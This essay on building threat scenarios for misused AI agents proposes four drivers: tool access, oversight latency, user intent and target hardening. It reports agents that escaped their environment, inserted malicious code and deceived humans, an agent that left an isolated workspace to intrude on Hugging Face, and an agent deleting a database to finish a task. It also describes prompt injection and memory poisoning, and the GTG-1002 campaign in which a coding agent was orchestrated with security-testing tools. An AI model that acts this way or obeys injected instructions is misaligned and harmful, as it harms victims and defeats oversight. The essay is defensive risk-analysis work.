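# Building threat scenarios for the misuse of AI agents from their drivers

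## What a threat scenario for an AI agent contains

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers, accounts and other software. Unlike a chatbot, which can explain how networks fail but leaves any action to the user, an agent with the same knowledge can scan a network, write and run a program, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary. People who build, deploy or regulate agents therefore need to know what a misused agent could do, in enough detail to prepare for it.

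A threat scenario describes an actor, a means, a target, a sequence of events and a harm in enough detail to plan against. "Criminals may use AI for hacking" is too vague to be a threat scenario, because nobody could test a defence against it or decide what the defence is worth.

Threat scenarios often come from brainstorming, but they can also be assembled from drivers. A driver is a factor whose value changes which harms are possible or likely, and each value it can take is a level. Four drivers seem natural for AI agents: tool access (the tools the agent can reach), oversight latency (the time before someone independent of both user and target can stop the agent), user intent (what the user wants), and target hardening (how well the target can defend itself). With four levels each, these drivers give 256 combinations, and each combination is the skeleton of a possible scenario. It remains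 to be seen whether this method finds threats that experts would miss when brainstorming, and how much less realistic its scenarios are.

### Three ways an agent comes to do harm

Misuse means the use of an agent to do harm, either by its user or by an outsider who takes control of it. In the simplest case, the user intends harm, as when a fraudster uses an agent to target other people's bank accounts.

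An attacker can also take control of an honest user's agent. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent reads them and follows them as if they came from its user. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists it among the risks that set AI apart from other software. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds "memory poisoning", in which the attacker corrupts what the agent remembers.

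An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting a database because that was the quickest way to finish a legitimate task. This should be called unintended harm, to distinguish it from misuse. It can be hard to tell the two apart afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived humans that summer. It is unclear from her list whether anyone had told the agents to do these things.

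The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs intentional harm with measures such as customer identity checks and detection of malicious use, and unintentional harm with accountability rules and failure analysis. Hijacking fits this pairing badly because the attacker intends the harm, but an identity check on the user examines an honest customer instead of the attacker.

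### Three questions about risk

The standard account of what a scenario is for comes from nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? One answer to all three is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

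Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01%, that costs $100,000 and injures two people. Paté-Cornell (2025) still uses this definition.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $1 billion both come to $100,000, but an organisation would prepare for them differently. What can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be therefore have to be kept separate. A threat scenario, as the term is used here, describes what can go wrong and much of the consequences. It doesn't give the likelihood, and readers can easily mistake a vivid story for a likely one.

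Each scenario sᵢ in Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. A list of scenarios therefore divides a continuous range of possibilities, and Kaplan and Garrick wanted the pieces not to overlap. They also answered a critic who said, in effect, that he worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of, not the ones on the list. They added a category N+1, "other", and asked what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. This fact is useful for reactors with years of operation behind them, but much less useful for agents, whose abilities and permissions change within months.

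Kaplan later added the practice of first writing down S₀, the scenario in which everything goes as planned. This suits agents well, because nobody can tell when a hijacker has diverted an agent without a clear statement of what it is supposed to do and whose accounts it is supposed to use.

Security people use the term "threat modelling", while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling". The Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the English text, defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. It notes that many people use the two terms interchangeably, and it avoids "threat modelling" because the phrase already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin gives a better reason: a threat implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have none.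 By that logic, "threat scenario" is the right term for misuse but fits unintended harm poorly.

### Who needs scenarios, and for what

The most formal use for threat scenarios is under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to the providers of the most advanced models.

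The safety and security chapter gives little detail about the scenarios it requires. Under Measure 2.2, signatories must develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk they identify, and the number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. They must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Measure 3.3 requires them to model the risks with state-of-the-art methods, building on the scenarios. Under Measure 7.3, they must describe the results in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

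The Code leaves the method open, but some requirements in its appendices depend on the scenarios a provider produces. Testers must be at least as skilled as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario, so a scenario with an unskilled attacker permits a weaker test. A provider can also treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one, and so avoid some duties towards outside evaluators, if, among other conditions, it foresees no materially different scenario. Because a provider that searches less thoroughly will foresee fewer scenarios, regulators have a reason to care how it arrived at them as well as what they contain.

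The same chapter comes close to naming the four drivers. Its list of risk sources includes access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, and the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect. It defines a risk source as a factor that may give rise to risk "alone or in combination with other factors", but gives no procedure for combining them.

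The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers still decide largely for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing.

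Developers need scenarios for their safety frameworks, the documents in which they state what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks usually rely on if-then rules, under which a given level of dangerous capability in a test triggers a given set of protections. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that such rules never measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the protections reduce it. A scenario connects the capability to the harm, and some developers already use scenarios this way. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes how Anthropic maps actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model is approaching one of the company's capability thresholds, and then maps the routes by which an adversary could misuse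 the deployed system. The institute found no public framework for some other companies. A developer without a framework can adapt METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template drawn mainly from the Code.

Security teams that deploy agents need something narrower than an estimate of harm across society. A bank that gives an agent access to its customer records, for example, has to decide which permissions to withhold, what to log, and who can switch the agent off at night. A scenario is useful to such a team if it changes one of those decisions.

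### Brainstorming and the complaints against it

A facilitator typically gathers security engineers, product staff and perhaps a few outside specialists, describes the agent and asks what could go wrong. The group writes down ideas, merges duplicates and votes on which ones deserve a full page. The method takes few resources, and it draws on knowledge that no general framework contains, such as an engineer's awareness that the billing system accepts any request from the support desk. Even methods intended to be systematic rely on experts. For example, Murray and colleagues settled their nine cyber scenarios over several rounds with four security experts.

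One complaint is that familiar cases dominate, because participants recall the attack that was in the news and a vote then favours whatever most of them recognise. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI risk assessment as a whole, which they say relies on selective testing and commonly cited hazards.

A list of ideas also doesn't show which ideas are missing. Garrick, writing about the nuclear industry's risk assessments, named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others, and those assessments took far more work than an afternoon's workshop.

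Finally, the exercise isn't reproducible. A different group would produce a different list, and usually neither group records why it stopped where it did. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that undocumented assumptions make the scope of a safety claim impossible to verify. Regulators face a similar problem when they compare companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds biological risk evaluations hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

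These arguments are reasonable, but none comes from a study of brainstorming sessions, and Wisakanto and colleagues propose a rival method. Trials that compare structured methods with free discussion are a better test.

### One scenario, written twice

Suppose a workshop produces this scenario: "A criminal gang uses a coding agent to break into a regional hospital and lock its patient records for ransom." Below is the same scenario written as levels of the four drivers.

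| Driver | What the sentence gives | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | A coding agent that reaches the hospital from outside | T3: runs code with open network access |
| Oversight latency | Nothing | L3: an hour to a week (assumed) |
| User intent | A gang that wants a ransom | I3: criminal |
| Target hardening | Only that the target is a hospital | H2: ordinary patched system (assumed) |

The exercise has already revealed two questions that the workshop participants didn't ask. The first is who, apart from the gang and the hospital, could have stopped the agent, and how soon. The company that runs the agent might close the gang's account within minutes or only after a week, and the attack would be different in each case. The second is how well the hospital defends itself.

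Changing one driver at a time in T3-L3-I3-H2 gives twelve neighbouring combinations, three for each driver, and some are worth examining. If tool access rises to T4, where the agent starts out with credentials for other systems, the gang may not need to break in. If intent moves to I4, state-directed or destructive, paying the ransom may no longer bring the records back. Workshop participants might have thought of either variant, but they had no particular reason to look for it.

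The combination of four levels leaves out the hospital and its patients, so it doesn't show how bad the outcome would be. It also leaves out the order of events. A gang that sends an agent to steal card numbers from an online shop may have the same four levels. The combination doesn't include the agent's skill either, although a weak agent and a strong one with the same permissions pose very different threats. And because the third driver records only the user's intent, a hijacked agent and an agent that makes a mistake can both appear with a benign user at I1. Someone has to add these details back before a combination becomes a threat scenario.

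Three fields have worked on parts of that job. Security researchers start from an attacker and trace the steps that lead to the target. Safety engineers trace how a system can reach a harmful state even when nobody intends it to. Their probabilistic methods came to prominence in the Apollo programme and spread to nuclear power. Climate researchers face more combinations of population, economic growth, technology and policy than they could model, so they describe a small set of contrasting futures and run their models on those.

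## Choosing the drivers and defining their levels

Almost any fact about an agent, its user or its target can affect how much harm follows, so an analyst cannot use them all as drivers. Adding a fifth driver with four levels would raise the example grid from 256 combinations to 1,024, and a sixth would raise it to 4,096. The choice of drivers also limits what the analyst can find, because two situations that differ only in an omitted factor will look identical.

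The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, tells organisations to document their risk factors, the scale for each, and how the factors relate to one another before they start an assessment. This is meant to make the assessment reproducible, which brainstorming is not. NIST defines reproducibility as different experts reaching the same results from the same data. The guide leaves organisations to choose the factors themselves.

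### What makes a good driver

A factor is a driver only if changing it changes the possible harms or their likelihood. An analyst can test this by moving the factor from its lowest level to its highest while holding everything else fixed. In the hospital example, what the agent can do to the patient records depends heavily on whether it starts out with a staff member's password, but the gang's nationality makes little difference.

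A driver also has to be observable. Two people who read the same description of a planned deployment or past incident should assign the same level. An attacker's patience probably matters a great deal, but it doesn't meet this requirement because nobody can determine it from a system log.

Drivers shouldn't overlap. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes a catalogue of attackers built at Intel, which records each attacker's resources and skill, among other attributes. By definition, an attacker with a government's resources has the highest skill level, "adept". This link is harmless in a catalogue, but in a grid it would generate combinations that can't exist, such as a government with no skill. In *Threat actor classification info for today's meeting* (2016), a message to the standards group OASIS, Casey explained that Intel had built its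 own taxonomy because his team could find none that described attackers "objectively and orthogonally" (orthogonal attributes don't overlap).

Two drivers can be correlated without overlapping in meaning. State attackers may choose well-defended targets more often than criminals do, but intent and hardening are separate drivers, since a state can attack a neglected server and a gang can attack a bank. Drivers can also influence each other over time. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers' response to a safeguard, which may be to change their timing, target, resources or method. If one hospital improves its defences, a gang may move on to another. A grid can include both hospitals, but it doesn't show the gang moving between them.

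The opposite mistake is to merge two factors into one scale. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sorts agents into four "scopes", from read-only systems that a person starts to fully autonomous ones. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Huang (2025) objects that this mixes what an agent can do with how closely people supervise it. One of his examples is a fraud-detection agent that searches millions of transactions a day on its own initiative but can't block any of them. It has little power and little supervision, so it fits poorly on a scale where power and independence rise together. The five autonomy levels in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) have a similar problem, because memory, planning and tool use all increase together on one scale. Huang separates his two factors in a three-by-three matrix but then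 multiplies them to get a risk score. An unsupervised read-only agent and a closely supervised agent that can read and write both score 3, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

Finally, a driver should suggest a countermeasure. Intel added motivation to its taxonomy as a ninth attribute for this reason. Its paper *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) explains that motivation has a significant effect on defence planning. The four drivers of the example grid meet this criterion well, partly because different people control them. Whoever deploys the agent decides its tool access. The agent's provider, or a cloud company that hosts it, can usually shorten the oversight latency. The target's owner can patch and monitor the target. Only the user controls their own intent, although a provider can check customers' identities and close accounts.

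### What earlier schemes include and leave out

The oldest relevant scheme is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in criminology in 1979. They argued that a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. Crime can therefore rise even if no more people are willing to commit it, for example because more homes are empty during the day. Three of the four drivers closely match these elements: user intent matches the offender, target hardening the target, and oversight latency the guardian. The theory has no separate element for the offender's tools. That makes sense for burglary, where the tools are cheap and ordinary, but an agent's permissions largely determine what a would-be offender can do with it.

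NIST describes a hostile attacker by capability, intent and targeting, each on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities. Targeting runs from attackers who may have no particular victim in mind to those who study one organisation and pursue it persistently. Vulnerabilities and security controls are separate factors. This describes the attacker more fully than the example grid does, but the intent scale is hard to apply because it measures both how much damage the attacker wants to do and how much the attacker minds being detected. At the two lowest steps the attacker doesn't care about detection, at the fourth the attacker cares very much, and at the top the attacker cares only as far as detection would get in the way of the attacker's goals. A coder (the person who assigns the levels) has to choose which part of the description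 to ignore when rating a destructive attacker with no interest in hiding, or a cautious petty thief.

Intel's library describes the human side in more detail. Nearly two dozen specialists spent hundreds of hours defining 22 types of attacker, including the government spy, the mobster and the untrained employee. They wanted to counter what Casey calls the "TV news effect", in which the most publicised attackers get too much of the defence budget, much as familiar cases dominate a brainstorm. The original eight attributes are intent, access, outcome, limits, resources, skill, objective and visibility. They allow tens of thousands of combinations, and the team deliberately kept only a few. Casey reports that assessors had been considering dozens of combinations of money and skill for internal spies alone, which could add days or weeks to an assessment. The library's non-hostile types include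 reckless and untrained employees, who do damage without wanting to. It doesn't cover who could interrupt them, and "access" records only whether the person is inside or outside the company.

Chin's seven dimensions describe AI risks rather than attackers. Besides intent, they are competency (whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful), entity (human, AI or both), polarity (one agent or several), linearity (whether the causal path is simple or full of feedback), reach (whether the harm spills over to outsiders) and order (whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect). Some of these, such as reach and order, are poor drivers because they describe the result and can't be set before working out what happens. The dimensions are also too coarse for choosing between scenarios. Chin classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear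 weapons as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. That description would fit both an amateur who questions a chatbot and a state laboratory that runs an agent for months. The dimensions also omit the target's defences and the time available to intervene.

The scheme most similar to the example grid is one that Shanghai AI Lab developed with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and applied in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It analyses risks by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability to identify threats that arise from specific combinations of the three. But each dimension is very broad. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion for models whose parameters anyone can download, lists regulation, user demographics, infrastructure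 and oversight mechanisms all under deployment environment. Threat sources include malicious users, flaws in the model and human error. An analyst would have to break each dimension down into levels before combining them.

Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In their account, a model crosses a risk threshold when the other three dimensions together outpace resilience, and they recommend judging this holistically instead of testing each dimension separately. Societal resilience is hardening on a much larger scale, and it could matter a great deal for a pandemic or a wave of fraud, where no single organisation is the target.

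The example grid leaves out enabling capability, as the hospital scenario showed. One defence is that an analyst builds the grid for a particular agent, so capability stays constant across all 256 combinations, and repeats the exercise when the model changes. This works less well for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that the relevant capability of these models is what a well-resourced actor can extract by further training, and that developers can't observe who does that. But developers already measure capability extensively, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds less systematic attention to deployment context and to affordances, meaning what a system's surroundings allow it to do. Wisakanto and colleagues include affordances alongside capabilities and domain knowledge when they search for hazards. Tool access is an affordance, and oversight latency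 is part of the deployment context, so the grid at least includes factors that capability tests don't.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the most practical and the narrowest of these schemes. It covers three properties of an agent: whether it processes untrustworthy inputs, whether it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and whether it can change something or communicate externally. Until prompt injection can be reliably stopped, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a single session, unless a person approves its actions or there is another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads messages from strangers, can search the inbox and can send mail. A spam message could instruct it to forward private correspondence to the sender, an attack that requires all three properties.

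The rule is easy to apply because each property is either present or absent. But Meta designed it to address hijacking, and states that it doesn't cover mistakes by the agent or attackers who use agents to increase their own abilities. The rule does include exposure to untrusted input, which the example grid lacks. If two agents hold the same credentials, but one reads only files written by trusted colleagues and the other reads incoming mail, a stranger can hijack the second far more easily. A team that worries mainly about hijacking should add this exposure as a driver, or use it in place of user intent, which will be benign in nearly all of that team's cases.

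| Scheme | Tool access | Oversight latency | User intent | Target hardening | Factors missing from the example grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine activity theory | No | Guardian present or absent | Motivated offender | Suitable target | The target's attractiveness |
| NIST | No | No | Intent, five steps | Vulnerabilities and controls | Capability, targeting |
| Casey | Only inside or outside access | No | Hostile or not | No | Resources, skill, visibility |
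| Chin | No | No | Intentional or not | No | Several agents, indirect harm |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Not separate | Within environment | Within threat source | No | Capability |
| Meta | Two yes-or-no properties | Only prior approval | No | No | Untrusted input |

Security schemes written for human attackers give little guidance on tool access and oversight latency, because human attackers bring their own tools and cannot be switched off. An agent gets its tools from someone else and often runs on a company's servers, so AI companies and their customers can influence these two drivers more than any others.

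### The four drivers, level by level

| Level | Tool access (T) | Oversight latency (L) | User intent (I) | Target hardening (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads only | Before the agent acts | Benign | Exposed known weakness |
| 2 | Runs code in an isolated workspace | Under an hour | Reckless | Ordinary patched system |
| 3 | Runs code with open network access | An hour to a week | Criminal | Segmented and monitored |
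| 4 | Also holds credentials for other systems | Longer than a week, or never | State-directed or destructive | Isolated or specially defended |

Higher numbers mean more danger for the first three drivers and less for hardening, so T4-L4-I4-H1 is nominally the worst combination. The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, so adding the digits would be meaningless.

**Tool access** is what the agent can use at the start. A T1 agent might search a company's documents and answer questions, but it can still do harm. Huang points out that a read-only agent can gather sensitive records from many places or map where an organisation keeps its data. At T2 the agent can write and run programs, but only in a workspace that is cut off from other machines. At T3 those programs can contact the internet. At T4 the agent also has passwords or access keys, for example to a company's live servers. Some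 agents don't fit these levels neatly. Meta's email assistant may be unable to run code, but it can act through its user's mailbox. It belongs at T4 because its credentials extend its reach even if it can't write programs.

Coders should record the access someone granted the agent and ignore any it gains later. If an agent starts at T3 and steals an administrator's password, it stays at T3. Otherwise nearly every successful intrusion would end up at T4, and the driver would measure the attack's success instead of one of its causes. The rule also keeps the driver tied to a defender's decision about which credentials to grant. For the same reason, an agent that escapes from an isolated workspace stays at T2, and the escape becomes an event in the scenario. Permissions from a malicious user do count. A criminal who connects an agent to hacking tools has granted it those tools, even if the company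 behind the model would never have done so.

At L1, the lowest level of **oversight latency**, someone independent of both the user and the target can intervene before the agent acts, as when an outside reviewer approves each step. At L2, they can intervene in under an hour, which usually requires an automatic alarm or staff on duty at night. L3 describes a provider that reviews suspicious accounts during working hours. At L4, nobody is watching, or those watching lack the power to intervene. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and a team whose agents can empty an account in five minutes may want to divide L2 further.

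Asking the user to confirm risky actions, which many product makers describe as human oversight, provides no oversight when the user is the attacker, because a fraudster will approve every step of the fraud. If nobody else can intervene, the agent is at L4 however many confirmations it requests. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer will usually be at L4 too. Tse and colleagues note that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer monitor how anyone uses the model.

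An honest user's approval doesn't lower the latency either, because the definition requires independence from the user. If a hijacker turns the agent against its own user, the user is also the target, and the approval counts as part of the target's defences. If the hijacker turns it against a third party, the grid leaves the approval out, and whoever writes the scenario has to add it. This is a drawback of the definition, although Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly.

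Latency describes when someone *could* stop the agent, but incident reports more often give the time when someone *did*, which may be much later. A provider that could have closed an account within minutes but took three days to notice it should count as L3, because it couldn't act before it noticed. If an overseer noticed at once and chose to watch for three days to gather evidence, L2 or even L1 would be right. Incident reports don't always make clear whether the overseer was unaware or chose to wait.

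**User intent** runs from benign (I1) through reckless (I2) and criminal (I3) to state-directed or destructive (I4). A reckless user wants nothing bad to happen but knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, for instance by giving an agent full control of a live database and turning off its confirmations. Intel's "reckless employee" is similar. If someone hijacks an honest user's agent, user intent stays at I1, even if the hijacker works for a government.

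I4 is the least satisfactory level. It groups spies, who usually want the target to keep running so they can keep reading its files, with saboteurs, who want it to stop. A profit calculation won't necessarily deter either group, which affects how much a defender should spend. But I4 mixes who gives the orders ("state-directed") with what the attacker wants ("destructive"), much the same fault as in NIST's intent scale. State hackers who steal money are rated I4 because of their employer, although their conduct looks like I3. Splitting I4 would give five levels of intent and 320 combinations. An organisation that faces both espionage and sabotage should probably accept the extra work.

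**Target hardening** begins at H1, where the target has a known weakness that attackers can reach, such as an internet-facing server missing an important update. H2 is an ordinary system with current updates. At H3, the owner watches for unusual activity and has divided the network into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach another. H4 covers systems with no outside connection and those with exceptional protection. The wording suits computers better than people, so when an agent deceives an employee into making a payment, a coder has to look at the procedure around the employee, such as whether a second person must approve the transfer.

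Detection by the target counts as hardening, even when it's what stops the agent. A bank whose security team notices an intruding agent and cuts it off within ten minutes is at H3 or H4, but the latency still depends on how quickly the agent's provider responds. Without this rule, the same alarm would raise the hardening level and lower the latency, so the two drivers would partly overlap. The rule also keeps responsibilities clear, because the bank can improve its own alarm but can't make the provider respond faster. When an employee runs an agent against their own organisation, the employer is the target, so its monitoring counts as hardening, and only an outside party such as the provider can reduce the latency.

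### What 832 banned accounts suggest about the choice

The four drivers rest mostly on reasoning so far. The largest body of evidence about which factors go with dangerous misuse comes from the AI company Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found these accounts. They were selected from the banned accounts because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their activity.

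For each account, the team summarised the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad aims such as gaining access or stealing data. The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact.

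Most accounts used the AI to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mostly malware, and 84% used it in some way to evade defences. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that marked high risk nearly as well. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

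Several factors that analysts usually rely on were weak predictors of an actor's risk score. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the score, after the team removed skill from the score to avoid circularity. The number of different techniques an actor used had a correlation of 0.27. Each of these accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. People who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

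Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous actors are distinguished by orchestration, which means connecting an AI to tools and having it carry out many stages of an attack by itself. Their main example is a group they call GTG-1002, which ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group connected the coding agent Claude Code to standard security-testing tools so that the agent could execute the attack as well as advise on it. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors. The ATT&CK catalogue had no entries for the behaviour that set the group apart, such as an AI deciding for itself where to go next inside a network.

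These results should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic devised the risk score, which measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack succeeded or how much harm it did. The finding about lateral movement may partly reflect how the score was built, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities it weights most heavily. They removed skill from the score before testing skill, but report no similar check for lateral movement. The sample is also limited to 832 people who used one company's models and were caught. The most skilled attackers may be the most likely to avoid detection or to run an open-weight model. If so, the correlation between skill and risk score could be higher than 0.28 among all attackers.

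The evidence for orchestration is weaker than the correlations across all 832 accounts that support the findings on skill and breadth. It consists of one detailed case, GTG-1002, because the catalogue behind the data had no category for orchestration, so nobody could count it. The case does show that the number of techniques can badly understate a threat. It is plausible that orchestration separates dangerous actors from the rest, but we would need a coded measure of it to know how well.

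The weak correlation with skill gives some support for leaving the user's expertise out of the four-driver scheme, although NIST and Intel both include it. Another reason to leave it out is that amateurs can use an expert's work. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and release the result for ordinary users to run.

The finding about interfaces doesn't rule out tool access as a driver, because an interface isn't a level of access. Claude Code can run in an isolated workspace at T2 or with a company's passwords at T4, and the study doesn't separate these cases. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so there was also less variation in interface to measure. Still, the finding is a warning that low tool access limits only what the agent itself can do, not what its user can do with its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot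 for malware and then runs it by hand needs no agent with network access, and may be just as dangerous.

The study can't test the remaining drivers. Guru and colleagues don't report how long each account operated before the ban or how well the targets defended themselves. And because they selected accounts for their malicious activity, the data contain almost no variation between benign and harmful intent.

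Orchestration is a good candidate for a fifth driver. It appears to change the outcome, and a provider can observe it in its logs, though a target usually can't. It also suggests detecting long sequences of autonomous steps as a countermeasure, and Anthropic is already developing ways to do this. However, orchestration overlaps with tool access, because part of what Guru and colleagues mean by it is connecting the agent to more tools. The rest is how much of the attack the user leaves to the agent. A criminal who approves every command and one who types a single instruction and leaves the agent unattended can both be at T3-L3-I3-H2, but the second can attack many more hospitals at once. Adding a driver with two levels of delegation would capture that difference but double the grid to 512 combinations. The example grid stays at four drivers to keep it manageable, so the written scenario has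 to specify the degree of delegation.

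## Combining the drivers and removing contradictory combinations

Once an analyst has chosen the drivers and their levels, a spreadsheet can quickly list all 256 combinations. Deciding which of them could happen is harder. Keeping impossible combinations wastes readers' time, but removing possible ones leaves gaps in the list, as brainstorming does.

### General morphological analysis

General morphological analysis is a method for listing every combination of a problem's main factors and discarding the contradictory ones. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, trace it to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. They describe later uses from engineering design to creative writing. In 2023, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey used it to study the future of advanced AI and whether people can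 control it, rather than the misuse of particular agents.

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains the procedure using a project for Sweden's rescue services, which wanted to know how well prepared they were for accidents with hazardous materials. The model had five factors, such as planning, training and equipment, and 768 combinations of their levels. A working group that included fire chiefs and engineers checked the levels in pairs to see whether both could hold at once. The group decided that a rescue service could not have a full preparedness plan if its staff had only basic training, so it marked that pair with an X and removed every combination that contained it. Ritchey calls this step a cross-consistency assessment, or a consistency check for short.

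The group judges pairs because there are far fewer pairs than combinations. With N drivers of four levels each, there are 4ᴺ combinations but only ½N(N − 1) × 16 pairs of levels. The example grid has six pairs of drivers with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels each, or 96 in total.

| Drivers, at four levels each | Combinations | Pairs of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 96 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 160 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 240 |
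| 9 | 262,144 | 576 |

Each pair in the example grid occurs in 16 combinations, because the other two drivers can take any of their levels, so marking a pair with an X removes up to 16 combinations. This saves only a little work with four drivers, since a patient person could read all 256 combinations. Nine drivers produce too many combinations for anyone to read, but a working group could still judge the 576 pairs in a few days.

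The shortcut misses contradictions that involve three drivers at once. T1-I2-H3, for example, combines a read-only agent, a reckless user, and a segmented and monitored target. Any two of these levels can occur together. A criminal could use a read-only agent to find valuable files in a monitored network, a reckless user could damage such a network with an agent that held its passwords, and a reckless user could expose a weakly protected database through a read-only agent. But with all three levels together, it is hard to see who would get past the defences. Checking every set of three levels would take 4 × 64 = 256 judgements, as many as reading every combination. In a grid this small, it makes sense to strike out the combinations that contain a contradictory pair and then read the rest.

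### Three rules for the example grid

An analyst going through the 96 pairs might write down three rules.

| Rule | Pairs it removes | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L1 with I3 or I4 | Attackers avoid setups in which someone independent approves each action | 224 |
| B | T1 with H4 | An agent that can only read cannot harm an isolated or specially defended system | 210 |
| C | T2 with H3 or H4 | An agent in an isolated workspace cannot reach a well-defended outside system | 182 |

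Rule A excludes two pairs, which removes 32 combinations. Rule B excludes one pair, which appears in 16 combinations, but Rule A has already removed two of those (T1-L1-I3-H4 and T1-L1-I4-H4). Together the two rules remove 46 combinations and leave 210. Rule C covers 32 combinations, four of which have already been removed, so it removes another 28 and leaves 182.

Rule C would have ruled out the kind of event that happened in July 2026, when an agent that had started in an isolated workspace intruded on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rule looks like the safest of the three because an isolated workspace is by definition cut off from other machines. But an agent that escapes still counts as T2, so the rule is correct only if the isolation holds. An analyst could fix this by redefining T2 as "never reaches another machine", but then nobody could tell in advance whether an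 agent was at T2.

Ritchey's distinction between types of constraint helps to catch this kind of error. A formal contradiction follows from the meaning of the words alone. In Ritchey's study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for example, a proposal to build only in the largest cities contradicted a proposal to give everyone the same quality of shelter, and no new fact about shelters could reconcile them. An empirical incompatibility depends on what people know about the world, including the present state of technology. Ritchey's example is that nobody can prevent earthquakes "yet".

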